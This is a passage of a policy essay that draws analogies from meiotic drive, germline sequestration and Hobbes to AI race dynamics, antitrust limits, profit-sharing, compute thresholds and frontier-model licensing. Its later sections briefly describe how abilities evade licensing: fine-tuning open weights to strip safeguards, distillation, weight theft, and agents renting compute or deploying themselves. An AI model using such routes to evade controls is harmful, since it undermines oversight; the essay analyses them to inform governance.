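The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, a typical effect of a cartel. Safety concerns might not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court held that a group cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

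Courts have reason to be suspicious, because competitors can also cooperate to avoid safety measures. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint research agreement to hold back pollution controls. Under the agreement, no company had to fear that a rival would introduce a cleaner car first. The carmakers settled without a trial.

Sharing information about dangerous flaws, or agreeing on how to test for them, is easier to defend legally than agreeing on release dates, because each company can still decide what to sell. The legal limit on cooperation began to matter in practice in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that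 this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because companies might use it to protect their profits, as the carmakers allegedly did with joint research. Guidance would be easier to withdraw, and companies would learn which arrangements the government did not intend to challenge. But subscribers could still sue, because guidance would not bind private plaintiffs.

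A government rule largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies don't make an agreement with one another by obeying the same statute. Companies may also lobby for such a rule together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that joint lobbying does not in itself violate the Sherman Act, even if the companies want a law that would reduce competition. Antitrust law therefore makes it safer for developers to request an outside enforcer than to restrain one another.

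### Asking to be restrained

In an open letter of 28 July 2026 called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, many of whom were helping to build the technology, asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

This resembles the double standard in Frank's model, in which members support policing that binds everyone but still compete where it allows them to. An employee who signed the letter and went back to work on the next model was not necessarily a hypocrite, because a common rule would slow every company, while a company that stopped alone would see its rivals continue. OpenAI's conduct was similarly mixed. On September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day it signed the Accord and announced products meant to make its AI more persistent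 and independent.

The letter is weaker evidence about the companies than about their staff. Its signatories do not decide when a model is released, and they give up much less by signing than the members in Frank's model give up by policing. A company would provide stronger evidence by accepting a rule that could cost it money, such as a fine larger than the profit from skipping a test.

The double standard is harmless only while policing is complete. AI developers are already competing hard, and the government has been reluctant to fill the gaps in enforcement. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised not to limit AI development and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police".

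## Fair meiosis: removing the prize for cheating

Cells also suppress competition among their genes by leaving success to chance, which, unlike policing, doesn't require identifying cheaters. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, but an egg or sperm receives only one. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is fair when each copy has a 50% chance of being included.

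Under fair meiosis, if an animal has ten offspring, each of a gene's two copies reaches five of them on average. A copy can average six only if the animal has twelve offspring, which benefits the other copy equally. A gene therefore gains only by helping the whole animal. Frank describes fair meiosis as perhaps the first biological problem that researchers understood as repression of competition.

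Meiosis in humans is very fair. *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis* (Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues, 2022) examined 41,189 sperm from 25 donors and found that each of a donor's two copies of a gene reached about half of his sperm. There may be rare exceptions. *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* (Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026) searched 26,865 male lines in Utah family records and found one in which 60 of 89 children were boys. A cheating Y chromosome could explain this, but the study had no DNA from the family.

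### When a cheating gene spreads

Biologists call cheating on this lottery meiotic drive. Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, gives a hypothetical driver that gets into two-thirds of its carrier's successful sex cells but reduces their number:

| Gene copies in the organism | Successful sex cells | With the driver | With the normal copy |
|---|---|---|---|
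| Two normal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One of each | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Two drivers | 8 | 8 | 0 |

While the driver is rare, nearly every copy is paired with a normal one and gets into six sex cells. A normal copy in an unaffected organism gets into five, so the driver spreads even though its carrier loses a tenth of its output. The driver keeps its advantage when it becomes common, because a driver paired with another driver gets into four sex cells, while a normal copy paired with a driver gets into only three. Eventually every organism has two drivers and produces eight sex cells instead of ten. Under fair meiosis, the same gene would at first get into 4.5 sex cells, fewer than the normal copy's five, and would die out.

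Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give a general condition. If a driver reaches a proportion (1 + *t*)/2 of its carrier's offspring and costs the carrier a proportion *c* of them, it spreads when

*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

The left side is the driver's loss from harming its carrier, and the right side is its gain from cheating. In Okasha's example, *c* is 0.1 and *t* is ⅓, so the driver loses 0.1 and gains 0.3. A driver that reached every offspring could spread even if it destroyed almost half of them.

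The *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes in house mice, cheats only in males, where it impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that 89.7% of offspring inherited it when only the father was a carrier. When only the mother was a carrier, 51.8% did, which is consistent with the 50% expected under fair meiosis. Averaged over both sexes, a rare copy is passed to about 1.4 times as many offspring as a normal copy, so it could spread even if carriers had a quarter fewer offspring.

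Mice that inherit two copies of the *t* haplotype usually die or are sterile, and more mice inherit two copies as it spreads. If carrier males passed it to 90% of their offspring and two copies were always fatal, it would stop spreading once about two-thirds of adult mice carried it. Yet Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that at most about 30% of mice in a population carry it. This may be partly because carrier males do badly when females mate with several partners. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links such mating to the haplotype's decline in one wild population.

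### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a reason why cheating genes do not ruin most organisms. A driver benefits itself and the few genes that travel with it on the same chromosome. The other genes share the harm but not the benefit. Because they are far more numerous, a suppressor can arise in many more places. Leigh later compared these other genes to a parliament that prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at everyone else's expense.

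A suppressor can spread because it benefits its own copies, even without selection for the good of the group. In Okasha's example, two-thirds of a carrier's offspring inherit the harmful driver. If a gene on another chromosome restores fair meiosis, only half do, so copies of that gene end up in healthier offspring.

Scott and West modelled genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of daughters to sons. They found that a suppressor spreads if it harms the organism less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces an organism's offspring by 10%, for instance, a distorter that reduces them by 20% will be suppressed, but one that reduces them by 5% will not. But selection often makes a weak distorter stronger, because a stronger one is passed to more offspring, and it can become harmful enough for suppression to evolve. Since suppressing a single gene usually does very little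 harm, they expect most of the surviving distortion to be minor.

They also estimated how much distortion remains over long periods, as new distorters keep arising and suppressors follow. For distorters strong enough to provoke suppression, the average is approximately

*k* × *θρ*_D / [(1 − *θ*)*ρ*_S]

where *k* is the strength of an unsuppressed distorter, *θ* is the share of genes that gain from the distortion, and *ρ*_D and *ρ*_S are the rates at which a gene gives rise to distorters and suppressors. In women, about 4% of genes could gain from a bias towards daughters. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is only about 4% of full strength. The total number of genes cancels out, so a large genome has no advantage over a small one with the same division of interests.

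The model leaves out drivers that kill rival sperm directly, such as *Segregation Distorter* in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, but suppression appears to matter for them too. This driver reaches essentially all of a male's offspring when nothing suppresses it, yet its frequency in each wild population is below 10%. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed it into 88 susceptible strains from North Carolina and found that 74 of them weakened it. Males with one strong suppressor had about 225 offspring each, compared with 104 for males without it, probably because the suppressor saved sperm that the driver would have killed. However, some suppressors may have spread for other reasons, since they are also common in Texas populations that lack the driver.

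Transposable elements get around fair meiosis by making extra copies of themselves, which raises their chance of being inherited. *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion* (Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt, 2016) describes how the *P* element spread through *D. melanogaster* worldwide within a few decades, despite causing sterility in some crosses. American fly populations soon evolved a way to silence it.

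In *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025) watched this happen in the laboratory. They introduced the P-element into three populations of 250 flies. In two of them it multiplied until around generations 25 to 40, when the flies began making large numbers of small RNAs that silence it, and it levelled off at 20 to 26 copies per genome. The third population never developed this defence, but the element stalled at about seven copies. Shortened copies, which cannot move without help from complete ones, had replaced nearly all the complete copies.

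Suppression can also fail to appear for a long time. In the 1920s, naturalists recorded 20 females per male in populations of the butterfly *Acraea encedon*, which carries a male-killing element. According to *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina*, later surveys found the same imbalance.

### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked in 1971 what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know which member they would be. He thought people behind this "veil of ignorance" would protect whoever ended up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in 1953. He assumed people had an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would choose the rules that gave the highest average welfare.

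Okasha argues that fair meiosis works like Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance. A gene that could rig the draw would do better in one of two sex cells than in none of three, so it could gain from rigging even if that reduced the total. In a fair draw, its expected number of copies is 1 with two sex cells and 1.5 with three, so it gains from whatever raises the total. Critics of Harsanyi object that welfare is hard to compare between people, but biologists can count copies of a gene.

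Companies usually know more about their position than a veil of ignorance allows. A developer that expects to win the race has less reason to accept equal shares than one that expects to lose. Ignorance might still help. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build advanced AI and found that it became more dangerous as teams learned more about their own and one another's capabilities. But *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* shows that ignorance of how closely partners are related can raise cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged.

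### A lottery needs protection

Fair meiosis gives harmful and helpful genes the same odds of being passed on, so a gene gains nothing by competing harder against its partner. It also requires no judgement about what the genes do, whereas a honeybee worker policing reproduction has to distinguish a worker's egg from the queen's.

Keeping meiosis fair can still require something like policing. For example, the small RNAs that silence the *P* element recognise its sequence. Another defence needs no such recognition. Before the sex cells form, paired chromosomes swap segments, which can separate a driver's poison gene from the DNA that makes its own sperm immune. The poison then kills sperm that carry the poison gene. Okasha cites David Haig and Alan Grafen's proposal that this swapping helps to keep meiosis fair.

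Leigh's argument also requires a majority that loses from cheating and can act against it. An AI company's investors, and employees who own its shares, are more like the genes linked to a driver, because they gain when the company wins. The public and rival developers lose, but they cannot act inside the company as a gene can inside a cell. A fair division of rewards among developers would therefore need an outside body with the motive and the power to defend it.

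### Sharing the profits

In 2020 the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. Companies might agree while none of them knew which would win, so the veil of ignorance would be partly real. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, which is now more than $100 billion. The rate on profits above that would start at 1% and rise to 50%.

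Suppose a developer can make an extra $30 million in profit by skipping a safety test, but expects accidents to cost it $6 million. The table shows what it gains by skipping the test if it must give up a share of the extra profit. In the last column, it can deduct its accident losses before calculating what it owes.

| Share given up | Net gain, losses not deductible ($m) | Net gain, losses deductible ($m) |
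|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 9 | 12 |
| 80% | 0 | 4.8 |
| 90% | −3 | 2.4 |
| 100% | −6 | 0 |

If the developer bears its losses in full, skipping the test becomes unprofitable once the share exceeds 80%. If it can deduct them, skipping the test remains profitable at any share below 100%. The windfall clause's top rate of 50% would be too low in either case, and its threshold is so high that profits from most races would never reach it. At 80%, a developer would also keep only a fifth of the profit from making a better product. Fair meiosis avoids this problem because a helpful gene still spreads when its carriers have more offspring.

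A developer could get around a profit-sharing rule by spending its profit on salaries, share awards or new data centres. It would also keep any customers and political influence it won by cutting corners, because such rules cover only profit. A tax authority could inspect the developer's accounts and would want the money, but it would also collect more when the developer earned more, even if the developer did so carelessly. Charities promised a share would want to enforce the promise but would have little power to do so.

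A voluntary limit is also easy to remove. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Equal caps and common release dates

California's computing threshold only determines which developers its law covers. An equal cap would instead limit every developer to the same amount of computing power for training a model. This would block one way of competing, but the prize would remain. A developer could still gain by testing less, and better algorithms would let it build a more capable model within the cap.

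A developer could also exceed the cap in secret, perhaps by dividing one training run among several data centres. Rivals would have a strong motive to expose this but could not see inside them. Cloud companies could see much more, but they earn money by selling computing power. A government with the right to inspect data centres would be the most likely enforcer, unless it wanted its own country's developer to win.

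Formula One has capped its teams' spending since 2021, and its governing body checks their accounts. Red Bull overspent in the first year, when its driver Max Verstappen won the championship. The governing body fined the team $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing time, but Verstappen kept the title. An AI developer that won a lasting lead by exceeding a compute cap might likewise consider a fine worth paying.

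Common release dates would remove the reward for launching a few days before a rival. If developers could release models only in January and July, a developer that finished in May could use the extra weeks for testing at no commercial cost. But one that needed three more weeks in early July would have to wait until January, so the rule could increase the pressure to cut tests short. More frequent dates would reduce this pressure, though they would bring back some of the reward for speed.

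Rivals would notice an early public release immediately. They would be less likely to notice private sales or a developer using the model to build its successor, a use that a proposed waiting period would restrict. For antitrust reasons, a government would probably have to set the dates and punish violations.

### Drawing lots

A government could also distribute scarce computing power or contracts by lottery among developers that met a safety standard. Once a developer qualified, looking better than its rivals would not improve its chances. Setting the standard would still require judgement, and the lottery would matter little to a company that could buy all the computing power it needed.

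Okasha points out that a single coin toss for all of an animal's offspring would equalise its genes' prospects just as effectively as a separate toss for each offspring. But companies would need many small draws, because a company that lost a single large draw might go out of business.

In the 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission used lotteries to award mobile phone licences. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many from speculators who didn't plan to run a network. One group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod, Massachusetts, to a telephone company for $41 million. An AI developer could similarly enter a lottery for computing power through several subsidiaries, or buy computing power from the winners. Losing entrants would have a motive to expose this, and the agency running the draw could disqualify the cheater and ban resale.

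Drawing lots may be more useful for choosing safety auditors. Under the Illinois law and the White House Accord, developers hire their own auditors, so an auditor that finds too many problems risks losing the client. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. The auditors became far less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories polluted less. The researchers also had some readings checked, so the improvement cannot be credited to random assignment alone. A state that assigned AI auditors in the same way would stop them from competing for clients by being lenient. It would need to pay them independently and forbid developers to offer them other work, since developers could otherwise reward lenient auditors later.

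## Germline sequestration and licences to train frontier models

Fair meiosis gives both copies of a gene the same chance of reaching the next generation, but many animals exclude most of their cells from reproduction entirely. Early in development, the embryo sets aside a few cells, called the germline, and only their descendants can become eggs or sperm. The remaining cells, called the soma, build the body and die with it. A licence to train frontier AI models would divide companies in a similar way. A few could create new models, while the rest could only use or adapt them.

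### How a germline works

In the worm *C. elegans*, the founders of the germline are separate from the other cells after only four rounds of division. In mice this takes about six and a half days, and in humans several weeks. The separation can be final. Howe and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed the germline founders from 16-cell sea urchin embryos. The animals developed normally, but their reproductive organs contained no eggs or sperm because no other cells had been able to take over.

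A mutant liver cell that divides too fast may leave billions of copies of itself, but none of them can become an egg. Except in a few cancers that spread between animals, its line ends when the animal dies. Selection therefore has only one lifetime to improve the way it cheats, but can refine a cheating gene in the germline for millions of years. The liver cell's ordinary genes do survive, because the germ cells carry copies of them. A body cell can pass those genes on only by helping the germ cells, so it gains nothing lasting by working against the germ cells.

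An early germline can also reduce the number of errors in eggs by limiting how many times the cells that lead to them divide, since a cell may make mistakes each time it copies its DNA. In humans, these cells divide about 30 times, according to *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016), while stem cells in the gut or blood may divide hundreds or thousands of times. If every division carried the same risk, an egg produced after 600 divisions would contain, on average, 20 times as many new copying errors as one produced after 30.

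A man's germline separates early in development, but its cells keep dividing. By the time he is 30, his sperm come from cells that have divided about 400 times. Some mutations make sperm-producing stem cells multiply faster, so a growing share of his sperm carry them as he ages, even though they cause developmental disorders in his children. So a separate germline prevents other body cells from contributing to the next generation, but the cells within it can still compete with one another.

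### Why some animals set it aside early

In his 1987 book *The Evolution of Individuality*, the biologist Leo Buss argued that the early germline evolved to control cells that reproduce at the body's expense. If any cell can still become an egg late in development, a mutant cell can produce eggs instead of working for the body. A gene that sets the germline apart earlier leaves less time for such a mutant to arise among the cells that will become eggs. Offspring that inherit the gene also set their germlines apart early, so the gene spreads unless doing so causes some other harm. In Michod and Roze's model, a gene for an early germline spreads for much the same reason.

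Howe and colleagues point out that the first animals probably had few cells, so mutant cells that competed with the rest would seldom have arisen before the animal reproduced. They think cells first divided into germline and soma because specialised cells were more productive, and that conflict between cells may later have caused the two to separate earlier in development.

A more serious objection is that most animals start life as a single cell, which already stops selfish mutants from exploiting cooperators generation after generation, because each new mutant has to arise and do its damage within one lifetime. Radzvilavicius and colleagues conclude that the threat from selfish cells could have led to the evolution of an early germline only under very restricted conditions, if at all. But starting from a single cell explains only why animals might manage without an early germline, not why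 so many have one.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose that the reason was the quality of mitochondria, which carry their own DNA. Cell division adds copying errors to this DNA, but it also tends to divide defective mitochondria unevenly, because each daughter cell receives a random half of the total. If a cell with 50 mitochondria, ten of them defective, copies them all and divides, one daughter may get 14 defective mitochondria and the other six. After many divisions, some cells have hardly any defects and others have a lot. Eggs made from these cells vary just as much, so selection among the offspring can remove those with the most defects.

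Producing eggs late therefore improves sorting but adds copying errors. In their model, an early germline spreads only when copying errors are common. Damage that accumulates with age, such as damage from ultraviolet light, affects eggs whenever the animal makes them. When it causes most mutations, an early germline prevents few of them, and late production evolves instead. Adding more types of tissue to the model made an early germline less likely to evolve, contrary to a common assumption.

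Plants, sponges and corals are good test cases for Buss's theory because they produce eggs and sperm from stem cells that also build the body. The theory's supporters explain plants by their rigid cell walls, which stop a cheating cell from moving around. That can't explain sponges and corals, whose cells have no such walls. If an early germline were essential for controlling mobile cells, cheating should be common in these animals, but Howe and colleagues found non-cancerous cheating in only one animal, the sea squirt *Botryllus*, whose colonies can fuse. After fusion, some strains stop helping to build the shared body and survive only in its blood and reproductive organs. Because fusion brings different strains together, this case is better evidence about low relatedness than about the lack of a germline. Biologists have also hardly looked for cheating in animals such as *Hydra*, where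 it seems most likely.

The mitochondrial theory explains these cases better. In mammals, mitochondrial DNA changes 10 to 50 times faster than DNA in the nucleus, while in plants, sponges and corals it changes at least ten times more slowly. Tube anemones, which are related to corals, are an exception that fits the theory. Their mitochondrial DNA changes fast, and their larvae already have reproductive organs, which suggests that they set aside a germline early.

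The theory also has weaknesses. It applies only to eggs, since fathers rarely pass on mitochondria. Planarian flatworms have no early germline, although the theory implies that their active lives should have raised their rate of copying errors. The 2016 model also used mutation rates far above natural ones, though a run with a longer life cycle gave the same pattern at rates about 100 times lower. *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy* (Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane, 2021) presented a later model with realistic rates for mice and humans. That model gave an important role to selection among the mitochondria inside a cell, which the 2016 model had left out.

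An early germline limits what selfish cells can achieve, but the evidence that it evolved for this purpose is weak. A licence for AI developers could still copy the effect. The mitochondrial theory suggests another reason for licensing. Every product built on an AI model may inherit the model's defects, just as every cell in an animal inherits the defects of the egg, so there is a case for having few models and checking them thoroughly.

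### The case for a licence

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the case for licensing frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. They concluded that voluntary restraint would probably not be enough, and that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing and a way to make them comply. Governments could secure compliance through licences or through a supervisor with the power to punish violations.

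They considered requiring licences to release a model and possibly to develop one. Only a licence to develop resembles germline sequestration, because a company without a licence to release its model could still train it, use it internally and have it help build a successor.

The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would expect to receive licences and would then face fewer new competitors. This is a reason for caution about the proposal, though many other contributors were academics, and the paper stated that not all contributors endorsed every claim. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law.

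Legislators have since mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which models to regulate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the main thresholds as 10²⁶ calculations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the EU. The number of calculations is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. A high threshold also spares small companies, because few developers can afford such large training runs.

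In late 2026, developers who cross these thresholds take on duties but do not need permission. China comes closer to licensing, since companies there must register chatbots with the authorities before releasing them to the public, but the rule covers release, not training. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

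### Amodei's proposal

The proposal closest to a training licence now comes from the head of a frontier developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

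Under this plan, a government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this "something close to a license to train". In September Amodei had suggested two ways to control the pace of frontier development. A government could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could stop models that reached certain abilities without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards a company for making its models safer. An ability threshold also stays meaningful when training becomes cheaper. But an agency can apply the threshold only to models it knows about, and may discover a dangerous ability only once the model exists. A sensible law could use computing power to decide who must apply for a licence and ability tests to decide what the licence allows.

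The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

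The wait would work a little like the limit on cell divisions in a germline, by reducing how often one model can shape the next before anyone has examined it. The table shows how many model generations could fit in a year if each had to help build its successor. It assumes no useful work on the successor takes place during the wait.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
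|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations a slow developer produces by a third, and a very fast developer's by nine-tenths. The rule suits its purpose because it slows development most when AI is close to running away. In practice it would slow development less than the table suggests, because a developer could keep working with its older models. It might also split a large improvement into several, each too small to trigger the wait.

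Both the 14-day rule and the delay are voluntary, so a rival can ignore them. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on AI capabilities, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh notes that the essay gave governments no role in enforcing these limits.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide because researchers measure ability differently and disagree about which improvements to count.

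Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and the first model with some dangerous ability takes exactly that many to train. The table applies the lowest estimate, the highest and a value in between. The last column shows how many chips could train such a model in three months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. At the start, training would take about 32,000 chips.

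| Yearly fall in computing needed | Calculations needed after one year | After two years | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

Even at the slowest rate, a company without a licence could legally train the dangerous model within a year using a third of the permitted amount, and after two years using a ninth. At the fastest rate, nine chips would be enough after two years, and inspectors could not find every group of nine chips.

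A government could keep lowering the threshold. The EU's law makes this fairly easy, because the European Commission can change the figure without a vote of the full Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. California's figure is harder to change because it is part of the statute. But lowering the threshold would bring in more developers, most of them harmless, and some supporters of thresholds want to raise them instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the figure will rise over time so that it still covers only a few frontier systems.

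A licensing threshold can serve two aims that conflict. It should rise with the largest models if the aim is to supervise the leading developers, but it has to fall as training becomes cheaper if the aim is to keep a particular ability, such as help with building biological weapons, out of unlicensed hands. A rising threshold makes sense only if society can defend itself against earlier frontier models by the time anyone can train them.

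Limits on computing power might slow the gains in efficiency, because researchers need computers to develop better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes this point and estimates how many calculations several advances required, including about 4 × 10¹⁹ for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The 10²⁶ threshold is 2.5 million times higher, so a licence for large training runs would not have affected the transformer's development. To slow such research, a government would also have to ration research computing, which would be far more intrusive.

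### How abilities get past the barrier

A company without a licence may not need to train a model from scratch, because it can download one whose developer has published the weights. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can run it, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Regulators cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

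The company can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, this is less than 10²⁴ calculations, far below the amount that would require a licence. It can still be enough to remove the model's safeguards.

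If the weights are secret, the company can still try distillation, which means training its own smaller model on a more capable model's answers. For this it needs only a paid account. The licensed developer can forbid distillation in its terms of service and look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but a determined company can spread its questions over many accounts. The company can also get more out of a modest model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a model trained below the EU's threshold can reach frontier-level performance this way.

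Theft is another way around a licence. A developer's weights exist in many copies across many chips, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that anyone has deleted them all. A thief who gets one copy has the result of the whole training run. This is partly why Anthropic says it is using its six-week delay to better protect its next model's weights.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because they could hardly contain one afterwards. One can accept his account of the leaks without accepting this conclusion, because open weights, distillation and theft mostly spread abilities that someone has already created. A licence could still control when the most capable models first appear, and give defenders time to prepare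 before the same abilities spread. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* suggests that this lead time may shrink, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement and lets poorer developers catch up.

Traits can also move in the opposite direction, as when a licensed developer trains its next model on text that other companies' models produced, or adopts a modification that an unlicensed programmer published. In this respect AI development looks more like a coral, where cells that build the body can also contribute to the next generation, than like a mouse, whose liver cells cannot add anything to its eggs.

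Records of descent would make such movements easier to follow. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond to a debate about whether AI systems could begin to evolve on their own. They want developers of high-impact AI agents to record the origin of each system's instructions, stored memories, tools, reward models, merged models and adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves). A regulator that found a dangerous trait in one system could then trace the others that had inherited it.

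Rana and Singh would also set conditions for release. For example, an agent could not rent its own computing power or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke every variant. These rules are useful, but most are yes-or-no conditions, and the letter gives no measure of how much ability to evolve is too much. The records also depend on honest record-keepers. A thief would keep none, and it may not be possible to tell from a distilled model which model it learned from.

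### Motive and means

A germline works without policing every body cell because a body cell has nothing to gain by escaping its role. Closely related germ cells already pass its genes to the next generation. A company without a licence, by contrast, gets no share of a licensed rival's profits, and it may want to build frontier models more than before because the licence has made them scarcer. Licensing blocks the means but leaves the motive, so it depends on inspectors who can find hidden training runs. Barnett observes that most AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would at least know where to look.

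A government could weaken the motive to train models illegally by requiring licence holders to sell access to theirs on fair terms. A company that can cheaply build its products on another company's model has less reason to do so, and it benefits when that model improves, which would bring it closer to the position of a body cell. But licence holders often sell their own products, so they would be tempted to keep the best models for themselves.

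Licensing would do even less about the race between the leading developers, because all of them would probably qualify. They would still compete with one another, as stem cells do inside a man's germline. The threat of losing the licence could restrain them. Under California's law, a developer that breaks its safety promises risks a fine it could earn back in minutes, but a developer that lost its licence could not train its next model, and its customers would soon start moving to its rivals. A licence is therefore most useful for policing the companies that hold one, provided the regulator is willing to take it away.

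## States and treaties as suppressors of violent competition

A regulator can take away a company's licence because the state's courts and police can shut down a data centre if the company disobeys. States gained that power by suppressing violence among people who were mostly unrelated, so they are the closest human parallel to a conflict mediator. But no comparable authority exists above states, and a treaty on AI would have to restrain them too.

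### Hobbes's argument

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as the English civil wars were ending. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he argues that people without a government are dangerous to one another because they are nearly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others. People fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. Fear makes even peaceful people aggressive, because anyone who expects an attack is safer striking first. Hobbes calls this condition a war of everyone against everyone, even when nobody is fighting. He thinks it would end farming, building and trade, since nobody plants a field, for example, if a neighbour is likely to seize the harvest.

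In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argues that promises cannot end the war of all against all unless force backs them: "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." He proposes that people give up the right to govern themselves to one ruler or assembly, each on condition that all the others do the same. Without that condition, anyone who disarmed would be at the mercy of those who had not, and anyone who slows down AI development alone faces the same problem.

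Hobbes argued that bees and ants can live together without a ruler, while people cannot, because among these insects the private good is the same as the common good. He was wrong about honeybees, whose workers lay their own eggs and eat one another's. The workers police each other in this way without a ruler, which weakens his conclusion that people need one. But a person who tries to restrain an armed neighbour may be killed, whereas a bee risks little by eating an egg.

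### How states formed

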